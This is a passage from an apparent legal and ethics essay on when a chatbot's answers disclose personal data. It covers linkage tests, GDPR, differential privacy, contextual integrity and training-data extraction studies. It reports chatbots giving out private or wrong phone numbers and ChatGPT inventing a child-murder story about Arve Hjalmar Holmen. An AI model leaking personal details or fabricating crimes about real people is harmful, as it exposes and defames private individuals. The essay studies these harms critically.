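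Beyond that factual question, the two areas of law differ. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, so a model that answers "she has a donated kidney" has copied nothing substantial from the choir's page, even though it has revealed the most sensitive fact there. Copyright does not protect a phone number either, though the number can be personal data.

Copyright and data protection law also differ on whether it matters that the holder of a file can't read it. An encrypted copy of a song is still a copy, even if its holder can't open it. After *SRB*, whether an encrypted medical record is personal data depends on whether the holder has a realistic way to find out whose it is. A court could therefore find that a model contains the text of a patient's record and still have to decide who could extract it and whether they would know which patient it described.

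## Does the linkage test fit a model's output?

When a stranger asks a chatbot how to reach Marta Vidal and gets her phone number, nobody has had to match two files. The complaint against the chatbot's developer therefore seems stronger than the one against Netflix, whose ratings file had no names. If publishing an unnamed record counts as disclosure because somebody could work out whose it is, then giving out a named record surely counts too.

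This argument works if the name is the only difference between the two releases, but usually there are others. Real subscribers had given nearly all the ratings in the Netflix file, whereas a chatbot's answer about Vidal may be a fact, a lucky guess or an invention, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone. Having the name completes one step in the older argument, but the other steps still need checking.

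### The older argument, step by step

A release can disclose facts about a person only if it contains them. Staufer describes a personal fact in a model as a link between a person, a property and a value (Marta Vidal, phone number, nine digits) that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it. But a model's answer can also state a true link that the model never learned. If a chatbot correctly guesses Lena Hart's work email address from her name and the museum's domain, a stranger can use it to write to her. The answer contains a fact about Hart, whether or not the model drew on her own data. That question did not arise with the Netflix file, because subscribers had entered every rating in it.

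Something also has to tie the fact to the person. In the older attacks, a voter list or an IMDb profile did this. A chatbot user often does it by typing a name into the prompt. Sometimes the output includes the name, as when GPT-2 produced a passage with a person's name and phone number. If neither the prompt nor the output contains a name, as when a model reproduces a clinical note without its direct identifiers, the reader needs outside data to identify the person, as Sweeney did.

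A chatbot can also supply the name. Gizmodo reports that when the journalist Matt Novak asked Gemini who owned a certain phone number, it correctly named him. Gemini's answer to that single question attached a name to data that had none, as a voter list can. Novak gives this number out freely, so the answer did him no harm.

A name doesn't always identify one person. Novak asked ChatGPT for another number for Matt Novak in California and got one that belonged to a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. An unnamed record that includes birth date, sex and ZIP code can identify someone more precisely than a named answer, because that combination is unique for most Americans and many people share a full name.

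Nothing in the answers pointed to Fernando, the Spanish engineer. Pérez Colomé describes callers who wanted to discuss an order of mangoes in Toledo or ask where to get a car cleaned. They had Fernando's number but didn't know he existed, so they learned nothing about him until he picked up.

The recipient also has to learn something new. Tonekaboni and colleagues sort leaks from medical models by what someone must already know about the patient to trigger the leak, and by what the model reveals. How serious a leak is depends partly on how much the model adds to what the person already knew. A user who types Vidal's name and gets her number learns all nine digits, while one who types eight of the digits learns very little.

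Finally, the test counts only means that somebody would use. Typing a question costs almost nothing, and Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter list. But one question may not be enough. *On the Privacy of LLMs* found that the chance of getting a real address from a model depended heavily on repetition. Its 315,000 outputs from seven models contained only 3 of the 1,806 Enron email addresses that occurred once in the training text, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The study was also looking for anyone's address, not a particular person's. Getting a particular person's detail that appears on a single page may well take more effort than anybody would spend.

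### No promise and no certainty

A release can disclose personal data even if its publisher never promised anonymity. Netflix told the public that its file contained nothing private, and the Massachusetts insurance commission believed its records were anonymous. A chatbot's developer might reply that it never promised to leave people's names out of its model, which would remove one ground for complaint. But if the commission had sold its file with a warning that buyers could probably identify patients, it would have misled nobody, and Governor Weld's diagnoses would still have been readable. A developer that copied Vidal's number from a web page may well owe her less than a hospital owes its patients. That affects whether the developer wronged her, but not whether the stranger who asked for her number received it.

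Re-identification doesn't always succeed either, and Narayanan and Shmatikov built a success rate into their definition of a breach. An attacker who knew two dated ratings could single out about two-thirds of the subscribers in the Netflix file, and failing with the rest didn't make the file any safer for those two-thirds. This weakens another defence a developer could raise, which is that a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the developer never chose to give out Vidal's number and most people who asked wouldn't have got it.

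Small chances also add up when a chatbot has many users. Suppose it gives the right number in one answer out of a thousand, and 200 people a year ask for a choir leader's number. The risk to her is modest, but if the training data include 10,000 people in her position, the chatbot will give out about 2,000 correct numbers a year. Chance is a good defence only if her number would have come up about as often without her page in the training data, which is the comparison used in differential privacy.

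A developer may also blame the user, whose prompt triggered the answer. KC and colleagues distinguish the company that built the model, the company that offers it to the public and the person who typed the question. They point out that a researcher testing the model, a criminal and an ordinary user can all cause the same leak, with different legal consequences. Under the GDPR, responsibility depends on who sets the purposes and essential means of the processing. Someone who runs thousands of queries and sifts the results resembles a person who re-identifies a Netflix subscriber, and Yakowitz would hold that person responsible. A user who asks one ordinary question and gets a stranger's number is much harder to blame.

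### True answers among invented ones

The developer's better defence is that chatbots make things up. In one test in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, the small model GPT-Neo-1.3B produced an average of 939 different strings in the format of a phone number from 5,000 prompts, and 15 of them were real numbers from the Enron emails. For email addresses, 27 out of 1,632 were real. When the prompt was an empty email header, 7.5 per cent of the addresses from the larger GPT-J-6B were real.

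These are low estimates, because the researchers checked only the Enron emails and the models had also trained on much other data. But a match showed only that a number belonged to someone, not that it belonged to the person named in the output. A recipient who has all 939 numbers and can't tell which 15 matched has learned very little.

In the older attacks, the doubt was about whose data it was. The Netflix ratings were undisputed, but nobody could confirm that the two IMDb users and the two subscribers were the same people. With a chatbot, it is usually clear whom the answer is meant to describe, but not whether it is true. In both cases, the recipient gets a claim about a person that may be wrong. Anyone who thinks Netflix disclosed those users' ratings can't excuse a chatbot merely because its answers may be false.

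The amount of uncertainty still matters. The Netflix attack measured it with the eccentricity. A chatbot user can ask the same question several times and see whether the same number comes back, since invented digits tend to vary. This check is much less reliable than the eccentricity, because Fernando's number kept coming back for businesses that had nothing to do with him.

Suppose a chatbot answers every request for a phone number with nine plausible digits, and nothing in the answer shows whether the number is correct. The table compares two such chatbots, one that is right one time in ten and one that is right nine times in ten.

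| | One in ten right | Nine in ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the number is the right person's | 10% | 90% |
| Average information gained, out of 29.9 bits | 2.5 bits | 26.4 bits |
| Calls made for each correct number | 10 | 1.1 |
| Wrong numbers per 1,000 requests | 900 | 100 |

The second row measures how much the answer reduces the recipient's uncertainty. If *N* is the number of possible phone numbers (a billion), *r* is the share of answers that are right, and all wrong numbers are equally likely, the average gain in bits is

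log₂ *N* − [*H*(*r*) + (1 − *r*) × log₂(*N* − 1)],

where *H*(*r*) = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*). Here *H*(*r*) is the remaining doubt about whether the answer is right, and the last term is the doubt about the true number if it is wrong.

By this measure, the less accurate chatbot gives away only about a twelfth of the number. Vidal is still exposed, because anyone can check a phone number by ringing it, and an ex-husband looking for her would do so. The chatbot raises a caller's chance of reaching her on the first try from one in a billion, by dialling at random, to one in ten. The European Data Protection Board does not count a correct guess as identification if the attacker can't tell which guess is correct, but here a single call is enough to tell. The wrong answers also do harm, since many of the 900 wrong numbers will belong to somebody like Fernando.

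Facts that the recipient can't check are different. Suppose a chatbot tells an employer that Vidal has had a kidney transplant. If one person in 2,000 has had a transplant and one in ten such claims is right, the employer should raise its estimate of the chance from 0.05 per cent to 10 per cent. The claim is still probably false, but an employer worried about sick leave might turn her down because of it. If nine in ten such claims were right, the employer would have more or less learned her medical history.

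The share of right answers shows that the recipient has learned something only if it exceeds the probability the recipient would have given the claim anyway. If an employer reads in a chatbot's answer that Vidal is right-handed, and nine in ten answers of this kind are correct, the employer has learned nothing, because about nine in ten people are right-handed.

Researchers usually need outside data, such as the training text or a web search, to confirm that a model has leaked something, because they want to know where the detail came from. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that models sometimes produce nearly word-for-word copies of text they never trained on, so even a long match can be a coincidence. Someone trying to reach Vidal doesn't need to know where the detail came from, which weakens any argument by a developer that a model has disclosed nothing if even experts can't recognise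 a leak without a second source.

Even when a model's output matches its training text, the model may have guessed. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, the models produced 1.4 per cent of the phone numbers that occurred once in the Enron emails and 1.5 per cent of those that occurred four or five times. If these were all cases of recall, the repeated numbers should have come up more often. Phone numbers within a company often differ only in their last few digits, so some of the matches may have been guesses. The models produced 26.3 per cent of the numbers that occurred at least 46 times, and recall is a much better explanation for those matches.

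The older attacks also needed someone to confirm their results. The two IMDb matches were never confirmed, which made the Netflix result less certain but the file no safer to publish. Similarly, researchers can prove less about a commercial chatbot when its training set isn't public, but users can learn just as much from the chatbot.

However, the outside data play different roles in the two cases. The voter list supplied a name that the hospital file lacked, so both sources were necessary. If the only way to check Vidal's number is to find the choir's web page, anyone who can check it could have found the number there without the chatbot.

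### Six answers and three tests

The linkage test is whether a recipient learns something new about a person they can identify, by means somebody would use. The EU test is whether the answer relates to an identifiable person, which decides only whether data protection law applies. The third test, from differential privacy, is whether the person's own data made the answer much more likely. All three tests give the same result for a phone number copied from training data, but they differ on some other answers.

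| Answer | Does the recipient learn something new about the person? | Is it personal data in the EU? | Did the person's own data make it much more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private phone number, word for word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A near-copy of a clinical note, with clues online | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is a coincidence |
| An email address, guessed correctly | A little | Yes | No |
| A detail the user had mostly typed in | Hardly anything | Yes | Usually not |
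| A false crime | Not about the crime | Yes, but inaccurate | Probably not |
| A detail that a search tool read on a web page | Yes, if they didn't know it | Yes | Not through training |

The phone number passes every test if a stranger gets it by asking for Vidal by name. The contact details that Subramani and colleagues extracted from Pythia are less clear examples, because the prompts came from the training text, which a stranger would not usually have.

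In one scenario that Tonekaboni and colleagues imagine, a company trains a tool for drafting clinical notes on real notes without direct identifiers, then offers it to the public. A user asks for an example note about a woman in her thirties, seen at a named hospital in March 2024 with certain findings, and the reply closely matches a real patient's note. That patient had posted a photograph from a sleep laboratory and mentioned the hospital and her unusual symptoms, so anyone who has seen the posts can tell that the note is hers and read what she kept to herself. The model plays the role that the hospital file played in the Weld case, and her posts play the role of the voter list.

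Tonekaboni and colleagues classify this leak as one that requires no prior information about the patient. That is true if the user made up the details in the prompt, but then the user wouldn't know whose note it was. A user who took the details from the posts already had a quasi-identifier for the patient. The match must also include details that weren't in the prompt, because any model asked for a note with those findings will write one that contains them.

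If the patient had posted nothing, the tests could give different results. The model would still have copied her note, so its output would have depended on her data, but readers might be unable to tell whose note it was. Judge Posner, who thought that nude pictures could violate a woman's privacy even if no viewer knew her, would presumably still object.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a correctly guessed email address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* counts it as leaked because it exposes a real person's contact details, whether the model copied it or followed a pattern. Luo and colleagues argue that it is not evidence of memorisation. Both are right, because a model can expose Lena Hart's address without having learned it from her data. If she asks for a remedy, removing every page about her from the training data would barely change the answer, but a filter on the chatbot's output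 could block it.

People care about more than whether a model recalls their data. Staufer and Morehouse found that 72 per cent of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names. GPT-4o could often state ordinary people's sexual orientation correctly, among other traits. Since most people are heterosexual, a model can score well on orientation without any information about the individual. But a confident guess could still cause trouble for the person, particularly if a colleague believes it.

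If the user has typed most of the detail, as with the near-identical fax numbers in Luo and colleagues' prompts, the model adds little information. Someone who already has eight digits of Vidal's nine-digit phone number needs about 3.3 more bits, and could find the missing digit with at most ten calls.

But the number of characters a model adds is a poor guide to their importance. Suppose a receptionist types in a patient's name, age and list of medicines and asks what they are for. The answer may be only "HIV". The receptionist typed nearly all of the text but still learned the most sensitive fact about the patient. The model probably didn't need the patient's records, because the drugs on the list may treat little else. The linkage test counts this as a disclosure, while the test based on the patient's own training data does not.

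### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, with three sons and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It added that the boys' bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen had received Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years.

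The crime was invented, but the home town and the number of sons were correct, and the age gap between the boys was nearly right. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. On 20 March 2025, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf (noyb, 2025).

The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy rule, which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. noyb has asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggests a fine. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI says that the case concerns an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has since updated its models.

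Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority by June 2025, an outcome noyb had tried to avoid. Its complaint argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no real say over the model, and that the company had probably opened that office to benefit from the Irish regulator's "protection by inaction". The complaint was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb's case page.

Nobody has independently reproduced the answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports failed attempts to do so with ChatGPT and four other chatbots, and notes that earlier messages in the conversation might have influenced the reply. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that the story could also be reproduced from other accounts, but it has not shared evidence of this.

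The true details are weak evidence that the model had learned anything about Holmen. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a reasonable guess for someone with a Norwegian name. Three sons would be harder to guess, but hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and many have asked it about themselves. Some invented stories will therefore contain true details by chance, and the people in those stories are the most likely to complain.

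Under the linkage test, the answer disclosed no crime, because he had committed none. At most it disclosed his home town and the number of his sons. The nearest equivalent in the older attacks is a false match. If someone had mistakenly linked another woman's depression to Joan Fisk, they would have revealed nothing about Fisk's health, but she might still have lost a job over it.

Differential privacy, which limits what each person's data can add to a model, would probably not have helped Holmen, because a model trained with it can produce a made-up crime as easily as one trained without it. European law covers his case because a false statement about a named man is still personal data. But the remedy noyb wants is awkward, because training the model on the facts about Holmen would put more of his personal data into it. An answer that the model has no information about him would serve him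 better.

Holmen's case also weakens the argument that invented details protect people by making the true ones hard to believe. A neighbour who knows that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons may take those details as a sign that the rest is true. Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

### A number from a web page

When Matt Novak asked ChatGPT for his own phone number, it gave one he had used for many years before moving to Australia. Gizmodo reports that the number apparently came from a PDF of a records request he had sent to the Federal Trade Commission in 2016. The chatbot also gave his old address, which was in the same document.

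A stranger would have learned something about Novak from the answer, so it meets most of the linkage test, even though both details were out of date. ChatGPT also made the details easier to find, because a user only had to ask a question, while finding the obscure document might have taken some patience.

Whether Novak's data made the answer more likely depends on which data one counts. If ChatGPT found the PDF by searching, the number may not have been in its training data. VaultGemma's mathematical guarantee covers only what the model learned in training, so even that model could output Novak's number if someone connected it to a search engine. If the comparison includes every document the system consults, the answer depended almost entirely on one PDF.

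A filter can block a phone number whether the chatbot found it by searching or recalled it from its weights. Claude, Grok and Perplexity refused to give Novak's number, and Gemini instead suggested his email addresses, which he had made public himself. These responses don't show whether the number is in the models' weights. If a chatbot finds the number by searching, Novak can also ask the website to remove the document, and the answer should disappear once search engines drop their copies. If the number is in the weights, removing the document will make no difference until the developer trains a new model.

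## When the recalled fact was already public

Marta Vidal's phone number was on the choir's public web page before any model trained on it, and a search for her name might still bring up the page. A developer can therefore argue that its chatbot disclosed nothing, because anyone could already read the number, and that a chatbot repeating it does no more than a search engine returning the page.

Netflix and the Massachusetts insurance commission could not have argued that the facts were already public, because outsiders had never been able to read the patients' diagnoses or the two IMDb users' private ratings.

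In some ways a search engine exposes Vidal more than a model does. It returns the whole page every time, including the transplant, whereas a model will probably never recall a number that appears on only one page. Models mostly recall details that appear on many pages, which are also the easiest to find by searching. The objection is therefore strongest for the details that models are most likely to recall.

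### What one public training set contained

Whether training text was open to everyone is partly a factual question. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images. The dataset had been downloaded more than two million times. Developers use it for models that connect images with text, not for chatbots, but its contents came from Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied the text for the language models Wei and colleagues trained.

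The researchers downloaded a random thousandth of the set, 12.8 million samples. Software flagged possible personal details in the captions and in any text inside the images. Many of the flags were false alarms, so they checked samples by hand before counting them. They found passports, driving licences, social security numbers, and credit cards with their security codes. They also found 142 samples that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, though many of these described celebrities or came from news articles.

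The researchers searched for résumés by keyword and found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. They then looked for each person online, and in 168 cases found a profile or news story that matched the résumé on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. Scaling this up a thousandfold gives an estimate of about 168,000 such résumés in the full set, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Some gave home addresses, disabilities or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

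The researchers counted only people with a public presence. The objection that the information was already public is strongest for this group, since part of each résumé was probably public anyway. But a LinkedIn profile doesn't usually list the birth dates of someone's children. The people described in the documents also hadn't always posted them where the crawler found them. The researchers traced one person's social security number to a military document on a social media account in that person's name. The copy in the training set came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

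Pages also stop being public. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the image links no longer worked, and about a fifth of those failed because the server refused access. One site that supplied 0.4 per cent of the set, or some 50 million images, now shows a login page. Nobody can tell from the dataset whether the site already required a login when it was crawled. None of this proves that a model would recall any particular résumé, but "it was on the open web" is true, at best, only of the day of the crawl.

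### Public to whom?

A public web page can still have an intended audience. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. These norms govern both what people reveal in a setting and who may pass it on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical appointment, where it is appropriate to discuss your physical condition but not your salary.

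Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* lists the factors the theory considers: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The choir's page gives Vidal's number to people who want to sing. When a chatbot gives it to her ex-husband, the sender and the purpose have changed. A defender of the chatbot can reply that the ex-husband could always have opened the page.

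Under the theory, you judge a new technology by first finding an older setting that resembles it and treating any departure from that setting's norms as suspect. You then ask whether the departure is nevertheless justified because it serves the setting's purposes or wider moral and political values. The judgment of a chatbot depends largely on whether you compare it to a telephone directory, which gives a number to anyone who looks, or to something like a choir secretary, who might first ask who was calling.

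Diamantis, a law professor, predicts that companies would usually win such arguments in court because they have more money and more practice than the people suing them. Earlier critics complained that two careful people could apply the theory to the same facts and disagree. This is a serious problem for a legal rule, but the theory can still help us think about easier cases. A caller who wanted the number wouldn't learn from either the directory or the secretary that Vidal has a donated kidney.

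Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, that training data can be available online without being intended for the public. Someone may have posted another person's address to harass them. A programmer who puts a phone number on GitHub, a site for sharing code, is inviting calls about the code. GPT-2 reproduced contact details that had been put online for much the same reason.

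They also argue that a fact can stay private even when many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before publishing anything. People also don't always control who knows facts about them. An Enron employee emailed his wife's Social Security number to a colleague to arrange insurance, and she had no part in the exchange. If a developer trained a model on messages about Alice's divorce written by her friend, deleting everything Alice wrote would not protect her.

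These examples make a good case against training on private messages, but a weaker one against training on the open web, because anyone can find a phone number posted on fifty websites, while a secret shared by 300 colleagues is still hidden from everyone else. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text explicitly meant for public use. The choir's page would probably qualify, but if the choir's secretary wrote it and mentioned the transplant without asking Vidal, the rule would let the secretary decide for Vidal whether that information could be used in training.

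### The effort a chatbot saves

In 1989 the US Supreme Court considered whether facts on the public record could still be private once collected in one place. A CBS correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company was dominated by organised crime figures, according to state investigators. The journalists wanted only matters of public record, which they could in principle have gathered from courthouses and police stations.

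In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, the US Supreme Court ruled against the reporters. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The government called what Medico stood to lose "practical obscurity". The Court observed that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the facts if they had been freely available. According to the US Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee*, the ruling protects such summaries as a category.

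This decision poses little legal risk to an American developer. The Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and it noted that whether someone can sue for invasion of privacy is a separate question. The footnotes even help the developer, because they cite an earlier ruling that a state could not punish the publication of a rape victim's name taken from public records.

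Practical obscurity is more useful as an ethical idea, because it makes the comparison with a search engine a matter of degree. The chatbot saves the user little effort if the choir's page is the first result for Vidal's name, but much more if the number was in an obscure PDF, like the one with Matt Novak's old details. A chatbot reduces obscurity most when it combines facts. One page might give Vidal's street and another the evenings when she rehearses, and a burglar could use the two to work out when her house is likely to be empty. A model working from its weights alone would have to recall both facts, while a chatbot that searches the web only has to find them, so the loss of practical obscurity is a better argument against search agents than against recall.

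KC and colleagues describe what they call a compositional harm, which nobody would notice by checking one step at a time. A harm is compositional if every step in the chain is lawful and necessary to the result, and the result breaks the norms of the setting where the information began and has a real effect on the person.

In their example, a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness confides in a chatbot that remembers past conversations. The chatbot later helps the survivor fill in an insurance form. It never mentions cancer, but its draft refers to regular hospital check-ups and a health-related career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues concede that someone could dispute whether every step is lawful, for instance by arguing that the chatbot used the conversation for a new purpose.

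That information was shared in confidence rather than made public, and it came from a memory feature rather than from training. The definition faces the same objection in Vidal's case. Suppose an employer learns of her transplant from a chatbot and turns her down for a job. If a quick search would have told the employer the same thing, the chatbot was not necessary, and the harm is not compositional. If the page has gone or is very hard to find, the chatbot may well have been necessary.

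### What California exempts and Europe does not

California's privacy law excludes "publicly available" information. According to Hong and colleagues, this originally meant government records. An amendment added information from widely distributed media, and information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. Information that someone shared with a restricted audience does not count as publicly available.

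Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion could cover a large part of a scraped dataset, but they argue that a company that collects billions of items automatically has no reasonable basis for believing anything about who posted them. Their argument is persuasive for a résumé on an image-hosting site, but less so for a personal blog, whose owner presumably wrote it. If Vidal wrote the choir's page herself, California would probably exclude both her number and her transplant, but if the secretary wrote it, the developer might have to argue that a choir's website is widely distributed media.

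The GDPR has no such exclusion, so Vidal's number remains personal data in Europe wherever it appears. The law forbids processing sensitive facts, such as her transplant, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A page written by the secretary would not qualify, however many people could read it. Even if Vidal wrote the page, Hong and colleagues think one could argue that she made the fact public only for a certain audience or purpose.

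For ordinary details, developers usually rely on having a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) explain how to weigh the two. Neither putting data on an open page nor the absence of a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers should leave alone, amounts to consent to scraping. But publication still matters because it affects what people can reasonably expect. Users can expect developers to train on their posts if the platform is open to all and warns them about scraping, but not if it blocks crawlers and says it forbids such use.

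The board suggests leaving out some pages that anyone can read, such as online directories of names and addresses, because the people listed may not realise how accessible they are. It also tells developers to filter out details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. Such a filter would probably catch Vidal's number but, as Brown and colleagues point out, it would miss one spelled out in words. It also can't recognise a sentence about a transplant as easily.

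None of this amounts to a ban. The board says a developer's interests would generally prevail in one of its examples, where the developer uses only text that people have clearly made public themselves, limits memorisation and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the draft's acknowledgement that developers may not know what they have collected, and that nobody can easily remove it from a trained model. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to the EDPB.

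In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a result when the person concerned asks. In the draft, the board suggests that similar reasoning could protect a developer that scrapes sensitive data by accident, provided it tries to keep such data out of the training set and the model's answers. The comparison to search engines may therefore reduce a European developer's duties, but it doesn't remove them.

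### An office number and an old address

Suppose a chatbot recalls the direct phone number of Ruth Adler, a city planning officer. The city publishes the number on its website so that residents can call her about building permits. Under the three tests applied earlier, this looks just like the leak of a private number.

Yet Adler seems to have no grounds for complaint. Her number was already easy to find. The city published it for residents, and those who get it from the chatbot want it for the purpose the city intended. California would probably treat the number as public, and in Europe a developer should easily be able to justify using it.

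Suppose in 2016 Tom Hale posted his home address on an open gardening forum so that another member could send him seeds. He deleted the post a week later, but a crawler had already copied it. Ten years later, a chatbot gives the address to someone who asks where Hale lives. He has moved, but his parents still live there.

Hale's address was also public, but only for a week, and he had posted it for one gardener. The person asking for it now may have a grudge against him. A search engine no longer returns the post, so the developer can't say that its chatbot only repeats what anyone can find. California's privacy law might still exclude the address because Hale made it public himself. Hong and colleagues complain that the law does not require anyone to purge old datasets when a page disappears. In Europe, Hale could object, and the developer would have trouble arguing that someone posting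 in 2016 expected a chatbot to give out his address.

Hale's case is much more troubling than the other, but it is also less likely, because a model trained on trillions of words probably won't retain anything extractable from one forum post. If other sites copied the thread before Hale deleted it, a model is more likely to recall his address, but then a search engine may still find it.
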